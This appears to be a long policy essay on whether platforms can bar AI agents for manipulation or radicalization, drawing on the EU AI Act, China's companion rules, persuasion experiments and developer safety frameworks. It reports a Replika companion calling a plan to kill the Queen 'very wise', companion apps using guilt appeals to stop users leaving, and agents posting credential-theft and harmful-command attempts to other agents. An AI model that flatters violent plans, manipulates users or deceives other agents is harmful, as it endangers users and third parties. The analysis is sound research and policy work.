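The accounts lead to different conclusions in this invented case. A labeled fundraising agent for a homeless shelter writes to a man who once promised to help. Everything it tells him is true. It reports how many people the shelter turned away last night, reminds him of his promise and says it will keep writing until he donates or blocks it. After forty messages, he gives twenty dollars to make it stop. The agent manipulated him on a pressure account, but not on Noggle's, because he believes nothing false and his guilt about breaking a promise is fitting. It probably did not manipulate him on the bypassed-reason account either,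 since he thought it over and decided that some peace was worth twenty dollars.

A platform can write a workable rule without settling this dispute. It can prohibit invented evidence, false alarms and appeals timed for when the agent has reason to think a user's judgment is impaired, all of which are hard to defend whichever side is right. In the fundraising agent's case, the platform should cap unwanted messages, which would relieve the pressure without requiring a moderator to decide whether it was manipulation.

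### What counts as radicalization

"Radicalization" can mean anything from accepting extremist beliefs to committing violence for them. Peter Neumann, in *The Trouble with Radicalization* (2013), describes a long-running dispute between scholars who focus on extreme beliefs and those who focus on extreme behavior. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko proposed separate "pyramids" for opinion and action in 2017, because the great majority of people with radical opinions never act on them, and some people join violent groups for friendship or status, without much ideology.

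Suppose a user comes to believe that religious scholars should replace the elected parliament. This belief is extreme, but in most democracies it is legal to hold it and argue for it. If the user later says that anyone who bombs parliament is a hero, they support violence. If they buy chemicals to make a bomb, they have taken a step toward committing it. Since 2023, British government guidance on preventing terrorism has defined radicalization as a process of legitimizing terrorist violence, so the user's first change of mind would not count.

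Platforms have good reason to draw the line at support for violence too. A rule against moving people toward extreme beliefs requires moderators to decide which beliefs are extreme, and many people once considered it extreme to abolish slavery or give women the vote. Support for violence is easier to identify and usually shows in what an agent writes. But a rule against it will miss an agent that spends months building up hatred and leaves someone else to encourage violence. A platform may still be able to bar that agent for manipulation if it relies on lies or exploits the user's state of mind.

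### The European Union's ban, element by element

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using certain AI systems, including manipulative ones. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the article, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to show that a system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique with the objective or effect of materially distorting behavior, and that there is a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and significant harm.

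**Technique.** The ban covers only systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. Despite the word "purposefully," no human needs to have intended the manipulation. In the Commission's view, a system may learn to manipulate from examples in its training data or from raters who approved its manipulative answers. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions. A label does not necessarily exempt a system, because the ban can cover techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

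Either the objective or the effect of changing people's behavior is enough for the prohibition to apply. An authority can act before anyone has changed their behavior if it has sufficient evidence that the system is likely to have that effect. The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that urges users to exercise hard without rest or water. The prohibition could apply even though the provider wanted to make people healthier.

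**Material distortion of behavior.** The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission uses a test from consumer law, which considers the effect on an average member of the targeted group. If an agent tailors its approach to one person, an authority may consider the effect on that person instead. The Commission counts damage to how people form opinions and beliefs as part of the impairment, but Article 5 still requires a decision. An agent that instills hatred in someone without changing what they do is therefore a borderline case.

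**Significant harm** may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it may fall on someone other than the user. Severity, scale, duration, reversibility and the victims' vulnerability all matter. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that promotes terrorist content or encourages violence against a minority. The Commission treats wider harm to society mainly as something that can compound these individual harms, so the prohibition is a poor fit for manipulation that only shifts votes.

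**Causal link.** The technique must cause the distorted behavior, and that behavior must cause harm or be reasonably likely to. Providers are responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and failed to guard against, but not for outside causes, such as a depression that began in the user's private life. Cases about lonely or ill users are likely to be argued mostly over causation.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that detects migrants' discontent and pushes them toward extremist views, including violence. Loneliness and grievance don't qualify as a social situation, because anybody may experience them. A companion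 chatbot that exploits a man's loneliness could therefore be banned only under Article 5(1)(a), unless he also has a disability, which can include a long-term mental impairment.

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which it describes as transparent, accurate and respectful of a person's freedom to choose. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, so a moving speech is not manipulation. The Commission also suggests that manipulation often serves the manipulator, whereas persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. This is a poor test for politics, because a campaigner who openly convinces wealthy voters to support a tax on themselves has not manipulated them, even if they end up poorer.

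### Enforcement so far

A company that breaks either prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

Authorities could not enforce the EU AI Act's prohibitions until August 2, 2026. Member states were supposed to designate their authorities by August 2, 2025, but many were still doing so in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Member states told the Commission that they had too little practical experience to judge whether the list of prohibited practices needed changing.

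Several bodies now enforce the EU AI Act. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities handle most others. A national authority would normally oversee a start-up's companion app built on another company's model, while the AI Office would oversee the model company's own chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement powers as highly scattered, even within individual countries.

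No authority appears to have penalized anyone for manipulation under Article 5. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it concerned agents that had hacked outside organizations, not manipulation. Lawmakers have meanwhile added prohibitions with much clearer targets. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that since December 2, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An authority can recognize such an image by looking at it and asking about consent, whereas proving manipulation requires reconstructing why somebody made a decision.

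Article 5 is aimed at providers and professional users of AI systems. Like the disclosure laws, it leaves account closures to platforms' terms of service. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a hobbyist who runs an agent may escape the part of the prohibition that covers operators.

A platform that copied Article 5 in full would almost never bar an agent, because it sees posts and messages but rarely learns what users decided afterward. It could instead require stronger evidence for more severe measures. If an agent has clearly used a prohibited technique, such as inventing a threat, the platform could reduce its reach or suspend it until the operator fixes the problem. A permanent ban could require repeated use of such techniques or evidence that someone was seriously harmed.

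### China's rules for human-like services

China issued its Interim Measures on human-like AI services on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. City-Yuwa Partners' Japanese translation gives the full text. The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide the public in China with continuing emotional interaction. Customer-service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they provide such interaction.

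| | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Techniques, or exploitation of vulnerable people, that materially distort behavior | Psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions |
| Harm required | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Damage to the user's lawful rights and interests |
| Emotional dependence | Covered only as part of manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | Providers may not induce it by excessively catering to users and damaging their real relationships |
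| Political content | No separate prohibition | Extensive prohibitions |
| App stores | No specific duty | Must check compliance and act against violators |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), where no other law sets a penalty |

Providers may not aim for their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or foster addiction. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use and let them leave at once when they ask. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. If a user clearly threatens suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

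Providers must also carry out a safety assessment before launch, and again if the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check these assessments and related filings. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, display a warning, suspend it or remove it. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can order it to stop the service, which is a greater threat to a business than a $30,000 fine.

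Besides manipulation, Article 8 of the Measures forbids these services to generate content that harms the nation's honor, promotes extremism or "historical nihilism," conducts illegal religious activities or violates "core socialist values." Historical nihilism is the official term for accounts of history that challenge the Communist Party's version. Content can violate these prohibitions without manipulating or harming the user. A companion that gave an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings could violate them, even if its user had asked for the facts and considered them calmly. Other countries could adopt the clauses on dependence and manipulation without these prohibitions, since neither clause depends on them.

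The Measures also do little against political bots. An agent that posts propaganda under strangers' comments offers those strangers no continuing emotional relationship, so the Measures do not cover it, although other Chinese laws may. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also concludes that the Measures probably do not cover providers based abroad.

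Around the July 15 deadline, Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down the personas that users had built. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so on June 30. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that some users had ten days to part with characters modeled on dead relatives, or with companions they had talked to every day for two years. Smaller apps kept running, and ByteDance, which makes Doubao, directed users to its separate companion app, Maoxiang.

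The Measures did not prohibit personas for adults. The companies removed them because the key terms were unclear and closing a feature was safer than guessing what the terms meant. Dong and Wang (2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University, recommend defining the core concepts with a general description and a list of examples. They also want regulators to consider users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection. This would improve on relying mainly on age, because a healthy seventy-year-old may be at less risk than a twenty-year-old with psychosis.

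### Chatbots and violent extremism

On Christmas Day 2021, nineteen-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he had come to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai," an AI companion he had created on Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise."

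Chail pleaded guilty to an offense under the Treason Act and other charges. In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a secure psychiatric hospital. The judge cited psychiatric evidence that Chail's lonely, depressed and suicidal state had made him vulnerable to Sarai's encouragement. But he also found that Chail had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. Chail wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians. Earlier in 2021 he had applied for jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family. He joined Replika only on December 2, about three weeks before the attack.

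This evidence supports the claim that a chatbot encouraged a man who already had a violent plan. It does not show that he got his cause from the chatbot or would have stayed at home without the chatbot. The case would be difficult under Article 5. Nobody is known to have designed Sarai to promote violence, and it seems to have responded approvingly to the plan because it responded that way to most things Chail told it. A regulator would have to decide whether such flattery was a manipulative technique or an incidental flaw, and then separate its effect from the effect of Chail's illness.

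A platform could more simply exclude such an agent under a rule against endorsing violence. The transcript shows that Sarai endorsed a stated plan to kill someone, and the platform wouldn't have to prove that the endorsement changed the user's mind.

Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, has focused on a gap in criminal law. In early 2024 he described talking to chatbots on Character.AI, including one that posed as an Islamic State leader and tried to recruit him. A person who sent those messages could have committed an offense. But only people can commit terrorism offenses, and it was hard to say who was legally responsible for messages that software wrote. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, published in July 2025, Hall suggested that the government consider a new offense of creating or possessing a program designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion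 or sexuality.

Hall's proposal would apply to someone who deliberately builds a recruiting bot, but probably not to a company like Replika's maker, whose chatbot agreed with a would-be assassin because it was built to be agreeable. The proposal is broader than a rule limited to terrorism because it also covers promoting hatred that stops short of violence. Prosecuting the creator would not by itself remove the bot from any platform, so the platform would still have to exclude it under its own rules or a separate order.

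Attackers have also used chatbots for practical help. Police said the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The FBI said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Neither finding shows that a chatbot gave the attacker his motive. A platform can require agents to refuse to provide bomb-making instructions as a security measure, without any theory of how people are radicalized.

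Researchers have tested whether models will argue for extremism when asked. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal and colleagues (2025) had models talk with a simulated user, and used another model to judge whether the tested models tried to persuade. Many leading models were willing to argue for harmful positions, and removing their safeguards made some more willing. In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, compared how six models responded to antisemitic and extremist material. It found gaps in all six, with Anthropic's Claude performing best and xAI's Grok worst. Providers have since released newer models. Both evaluations examined what models wrote, so neither can show how many people such text would radicalize.

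People who believe that chatbots contribute to radicalization point out that chatbots are available all night, rarely disagree and talk in private, where no friend can object. Skeptics reply that the known attackers already had grievances, illnesses or plans, and that police find chatbot conversations because they search suspects' phones after an attack. Police don't search the phones of the millions of users who had similar conversations and hurt nobody. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use such chatbots, which is difficult because attacks are so rare. For now, the evidence justifies barring agents that endorse violence, but an attacker's use of a chatbot is not enough to show that the chatbot contributed to the attack.

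### Four agents

**An honest advocate of an extreme view.** A labeled agent argues that the state should abolish all private property. It cites real evidence, admits the strongest objections and rejects violence. This is persuasion, so the conduct ground does not apply, even if the agent wins over thousands of people. Article 5 does not apply either. But if the agent operates as a companion in China, its arguments could violate Article 8 even if they are honest.

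The agent's honesty has to cover more than individual facts. The European Commission notes that accurate information can mislead if it is presented in a way that distorts a person's decision. An agent that reports every crime by immigrants, and no other crimes, could give readers a false picture even if every report is true. Human campaigners often do this too, so a platform that bars agents for it should be able to point to a pattern that a correction would not fix, rather than a single one-sided post.

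**A companion that fosters dependence.** A woman talks to a labeled companion for four hours a day and has stopped seeing her friends. How the companion responds when she tries to leave is better evidence of manipulation than the hours alone, since she may enjoy the conversations or have had few friends to begin with. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. More than a third of the time, the app responded with a tactic such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, these tactics kept people talking well after they had said goodbye, often out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

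A platform can prohibit those messages without deciding how much companionship is healthy. The Commission similarly does not object to a companion that is merely engaging, but the ban may apply to one that uses emotional cues to create dependence likely to cause serious harm. Under China's Measures, inducing dependence that damages the user's real relationships can be a violation even without psychological injury.

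Exclusion may also distress the people it is supposed to protect if they depend on the barred companion, as the Chinese closures showed. The platform should therefore first require the operator to remove the manipulative messages. If the platform has to close the service, it should give users notice and a way to keep their conversations, unless the companion is encouraging suicide or violence and must stop immediately.

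**An agent that argues against conspiracy theories.** A man who thinks the moon landings were faked changes his mind after a labeled agent shows him the evidence that they took place. Experiments have found that language models can change such beliefs with facts and arguments. Like the advocate of abolishing property, this agent is persuading people, so a platform that barred agents simply for changing political or historical beliefs would have to exclude both.

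If the agent persuades the man by inventing a deathbed confession from a leading moon-landing skeptic, it has manipulated him, even though his new belief is true. A platform that tolerates such fabrications when it likes the conclusion is judging opinions, and can no longer claim to police only methods. Article 5 would probably not apply with or without the fabrication, since giving up the belief that the moon landing was faked is unlikely to cause significant harm.

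**An agent that manipulates other agents.** On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the audience is mostly software. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) analyzed 228,684 posts published by more than 39,500 accounts between January 28 and February 13, 2026. Using a language model, the researchers classed 12.88% of the posts as manipulative, meaning they used false authority, urgency, fear or demands for obedience to steer beliefs or behavior. They classed another 3.7% as toxic, meaning openly hostile, and 1.48% as malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords or get agents to run harmful commands.

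The manipulation figure is the least reliable of these. When experts checked about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and the researchers warn that the category may be too broad. An agent that tells others to "update now or lose your data" might be manipulating them or giving good advice. Posts that showed several kinds of harm went into the most serious category, so manipulative posts that also tried to steal passwords counted as malicious rather than manipulative. Experts separately reviewed the posts flagged as malicious and confirmed signs of technical threats.

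It is also unclear how many of the manipulators were agents. Humans could post through agent accounts, and two spam campaigns produced thousands of posts in bursts, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute. Human operators also wrote the files that set their agents' personalities and posting rules. Banning an agent may therefore achieve very little if its operator can register another one.

Under the definition used here, only people can be manipulated, because only people have autonomy that others ought to respect. Tricking an agent still matters when the agent is acting for someone. If a post persuades a shopping agent that its owner has approved a purchase, the owner loses money without having read the post. Article 5 fits this case poorly because it requires a distortion of a person's behavior, and the owner did nothing. Fraud and computer-misuse laws fit better.

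A network for agents can therefore exclude accounts that try to steal credentials, impersonate an owner or get other agents to run harmful code, without deciding whether a post unfairly plays on a machine's fears. On the Moltbook figures, a rule against malicious posts would affect about one post in seventy, compared with about one in eight for a rule against everything the model classed as manipulative.

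## Barring agents for what they are predicted to do

A platform that relies on a conduct rule has to wait until an agent has mistreated somebody. The prediction ground lets the platform bar an agent earlier, based on a forecast. The forecast is easy to justify for the campaign agent that tried to frighten hesitant voters in tests, because someone saw it misbehave. Most forecasts rest on weaker evidence, such as a study in which the model behind an agent changed people's minds.

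### What a forecast has to establish

Before a platform can say that an agent is likely to harm people through manipulation, it needs evidence on four points:

1. The agent is able to change what people believe or do.
2. It tends to use illegitimate means, such as invented evidence, in the job its operator has given it.
3. It will reach people, and they will pay attention.
4. People will come to harm, or harm others, if it moves them.

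An agent can meet any three of these without meeting the fourth. A clumsy propaganda bot may reach a large audience and persuade nobody. A skilled debater that uses only true evidence may change a million minds without manipulating anyone. A bot that lies in every post may have few followers, and one that deceives thousands of people into thinking bats are blind does too little harm to justify a ban.

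Researchers usually measure an agent's persuasive ability separately from its response to harmful requests, and the results can conflict. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Each developer's models were more persuasive overall than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Claude also ranked best, and Grok worst, in the Anti-Defamation League's comparison of how models respond to extremist material. The two studies may have tested different versions of the models, but a platform that barred agents for persuasive ability alone would have started with the model family that handled extremist material best.

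Google DeepMind now measures a model's success at changing people ("efficacy") separately from its tendency to use manipulative techniques ("propensity"). In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India who dealt with questions of public policy, finance or health.

### Ability

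The best evidence that AI can out-persuade people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of fourteen minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

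The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives average shifts, in points, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
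| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to about a debater's length and pace, roughly 55 words per message and a minute and a half between messages. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second.

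A platform can impose similar limits on any agent as a milder alternative to exclusion. These limits don't make an agent harmless, because the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion and an operator can run thousands of copies at once.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI's advantage therefore held when people had to give up a little real money, although the stakes were much lower than in a vote or a decision about life savings.

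### Tendency

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade by giving information. Their results therefore concern what models can do when told to persuade, and are of little help in predicting how an agent will behave when its operator has given it another task, such as answering questions about roses.

They also show why a persuasion score cannot separate honest agents from dishonest ones. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed version, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), so a platform that waits for users to complain about an agent's honesty will miss agents that lie fluently.

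An operator's instructions can greatly change how an agent tends to behave. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models permitted to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Instructing a model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A platform therefore has to test the agent as its operator has configured it, because a test of the underlying model leaves out the operator's instructions.

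A forecast about one version of a model may be wrong about the next. Kowal and colleagues found in 2025 that many leading models would argue for harmful positions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a later comparison by the safety research group FAR.AI, found that GPT and Claude models had become less likely to do so, while Gemini had become more likely. An attempt to persuade is also weaker evidence for barring an agent than an attempt to deceive.

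An agent can shift opinions without being instructed to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, a chatbot with no persuasive instructions moved opinions by 0.37 on a scale from −5 to 5. A chatbot that argued for one side moved them by 0.38 in the opposite direction, and one that argued for the other side moved them by 0.96. A platform that treated every measurable shift as a sign of manipulative intent would have to bar even the chatbot with no persuasive instructions.

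### Reach

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Laboratory studies mostly measure acceptance, because the participants have already agreed to read the message.

Outside the laboratory, most people don't agree to talk with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to canvass by text message. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of that length.

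Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did about 90% of the known spending on AI-generated ads, yet polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because election results have many causes and seeing an ad is different from conversing with an AI. A more informative comparison is cost. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but modest for a technology that can write at almost no cost.

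*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested chatbot persuasion when users aren't focused on the subject. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

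Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. This is persuasive for chatbots that people open for their own purposes, but less reassuring about agents on a social platform, which can reply to strangers who never asked for a conversation, even if they can't make them continue it.

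### A worked example

A weak effect on many people can be compared with a strong effect on a few by multiplying the number of people reached by the average shift. A covert agent that moved 100,000 people by an average of 1 point each would produce a total shift of 100,000 points. An agent that persuaded openly and moved people by 21 points each would match that total by reaching about 4,800 people.

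Neither total shows how many people changed sides. On a yes-or-no question, an average shift of 1 point among 100,000 people means a net gain of about 1,000 people for the favored side. That could be 1,000 people switching to it, or 3,000 switching to it and 2,000 switching away. On an agreement scale from 0 to 100, the same total could come from all 100,000 people moving from 40 to 41, with none changing sides, or from 2,000 people each moving 50 points while the rest stayed where they were.

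The comparison also depends on the unit of measurement. Velez and colleagues report the two effects as 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a measure of how far people moved relative to how widely opinions varied. In these units, the open conversation was about eleven times as effective, rather than twenty-one, and the open persuader would need to reach roughly 9,400 people to match the covert agent.

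A platform that used only a reach threshold would review the agent with 100,000 readers and miss the one with 4,800 willing conversation partners, although both have the same total effect. Follower counts are a particularly poor measure because they include people who scroll past. Minutes of conversation on a subject, or the number of people who reply more than once, would better match the exposure measured in the experiments.

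The effect of covertness is harder to judge from this experiment. The chatbot hid its purpose, though participants knew they were using a chatbot. It also had to wait for the subject to come up, so its users encountered far less argument about the policy than people who sat down to debate it. The weak result may be due more to that limited exposure than to the secrecy.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a hidden purpose. The researchers tested British participants on sixty policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade reduced its persuasive effect on every issue, by an estimated two points or more. A label saying only that it was an AI made little difference. Hiding a persuasive purpose therefore seems to make a conversation more persuasive, but the need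 to stay hidden limits how much an agent can say.

A platform should not assume that covert agents are more effective than open ones, although it can still bar them for concealment. It could also require an agent instructed to change people's minds to disclose that instruction, which would be a better disclosure than "this account is an AI." Short AI literacy lessons for users may help too, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found, and they don't require barring the agent.

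### Groups of personas

When one operator runs many accounts, their reach is harder to count, and their apparent agreement may also make them more influential. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of agreement by having participants discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several that shared a position. With the content of the conversation held constant, participants who talked with several agents felt more social pressure and moved further toward the agents' view. They knew they were talking to AI, so the pressure didn't depend on mistaking the agents for people.

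Coordination may take little effort. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Ye and colleagues simulated an influence campaign on a social network. Agents coordinated almost as well when they merely knew who their teammates were as when they discussed and voted on a strategy. The audience was also software, so the result does not show whether people would believe the agents.

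Reports from real networks are less alarming so far. Tadepalli describes hundreds of fake accounts that posted against US controls on chip exports, with no sign that they changed anyone's mind. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that had used its models covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering. However, these reports cover only operations that somebody caught, and a successful one would be harder to find.

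A threshold applied to each account separately is easy to evade. An operator with 200 accounts of 500 readers each stays below a limit of 10,000 readers per account while reaching up to 100,000 people. If the same 500 people read all 200 accounts, adding up the audiences exaggerates the reach but misses the pressure on readers from seeing many accounts appear to agree. A platform would have to count the distinct people each operator reaches and how many of the operator's accounts each person reads.

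### Harm

The political experiments measured changes of opinion on ordinary policy questions. Someone who comes to support a different housing policy has not been harmed, whoever persuaded them. Forecasting harm also requires predicting that people will act on their changed beliefs, which is uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes did not correspond to its effects on behavior. In Costello and colleagues' study, talking to the model that promoted conspiracies made participants believe them more but had little effect on the social media posts they then drafted.

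Much of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the average shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no remaining effect from the humans and no effect on a new decision about donating.

Predictions that an agent will radicalize people need particular care. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether an AI could strengthen or weaken people's existing political views. The AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the study found no evidence that it could increase that confidence. Costello and colleagues did increase belief in conspiracies among people who were initially unsure. Together, the studies give more reason to fear that an agent will mislead undecided people than that it will strengthen views people already hold. Neither study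 followed people into an extremist movement, and ordinary survey participants may differ from the few people at risk of violence.

### Thresholds that developers already use

AI developers already make predictions of this kind when they decide whether and how to release a model. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the level exploratory. A model reaches the level if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, so that one could reasonably expect additional harm "at severe scale."

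Google can still release a model that reaches the level, but it must first judge that safeguards have reduced the risk enough and document the argument for this in a safety case. It may consider how widely it will deploy the model and what rival models can already do. Google recommends a lower level of security against theft for such a model than for models that could automate AI research, because it expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and believes society has ways to defend itself.

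The level focuses on ability and harm. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro (2025) explains that the framework considers harmful outcomes because it is concerned with capabilities. Whether a model gets its results by fair means matters less to the framework. The level remains in use, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a separate assessment of harmful manipulation with outside testing. But Google makes the final judgment on its own product, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, criticizes its limited external accountability.

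Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories must assess their most powerful models for four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as strategically distorting beliefs or behavior through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This is broader than the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques because persuasion alone can qualify. Signatories are also asked to consider a model's tendencies and its number of users, so the code comes closer to covering all four points. The code is voluntary, and signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk.

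OpenAI has moved in the other direction. Its first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion and reserved the highest risk level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interests. The *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped that category and kept three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. In its announcement, the company said it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

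Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this removal. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to provide part of the defense against persuasion but thought this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking it. Mowshowitz has a point about the old top level, since a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests would be dangerous. For ordinary persuasion, OpenAI's replacement rules have the advantage of addressing what people use a model for. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) keeps persuasion and manipulation among its seven areas of frontier risk, so developers have not agreed on whether to track persuasion as a frontier risk.

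### Using such a threshold for admission

A platform that borrowed one of these thresholds would be judging agents by a test designed for models. The same persuasive model may power a propaganda account, a suicide-prevention service and a bookshop's help desk. If the platform refused every agent built on that model, it would be ignoring the operators' purposes and instructions. Leading models from several companies now persuade better than skilled people, so a threshold set at human expert level would exclude most capable agents at once.

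Google's severity level would also be too high for a platform, because Google designed it for harm on a very large scale. A platform has good reason to bar a companion bot that estranges thirty people from their families, but that bot would never approach Google's level. A platform also cannot safely copy Google's allowance for what rival models can do. If each new manipulative agent adds little to the number already present, a platform that made this allowance would admit all of them.

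A developer can test a model at length before release but can't foresee every use, while a platform sees where an agent posts and how many people answer but often doesn't know which model it runs on. The operator can change the model or the instructions the day after admission, much as TomWikiAssist's operator apparently changed its software. An admission test would therefore have to come with a requirement that operators report significant changes, and with spot checks to catch those who don't.

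Platforms also differ from Google in who is affected when they overestimate a risk. Google delays its own product, while a platform excludes someone else's agent, whose operator may have no comparable place to go.

### Whether to act before harm occurs

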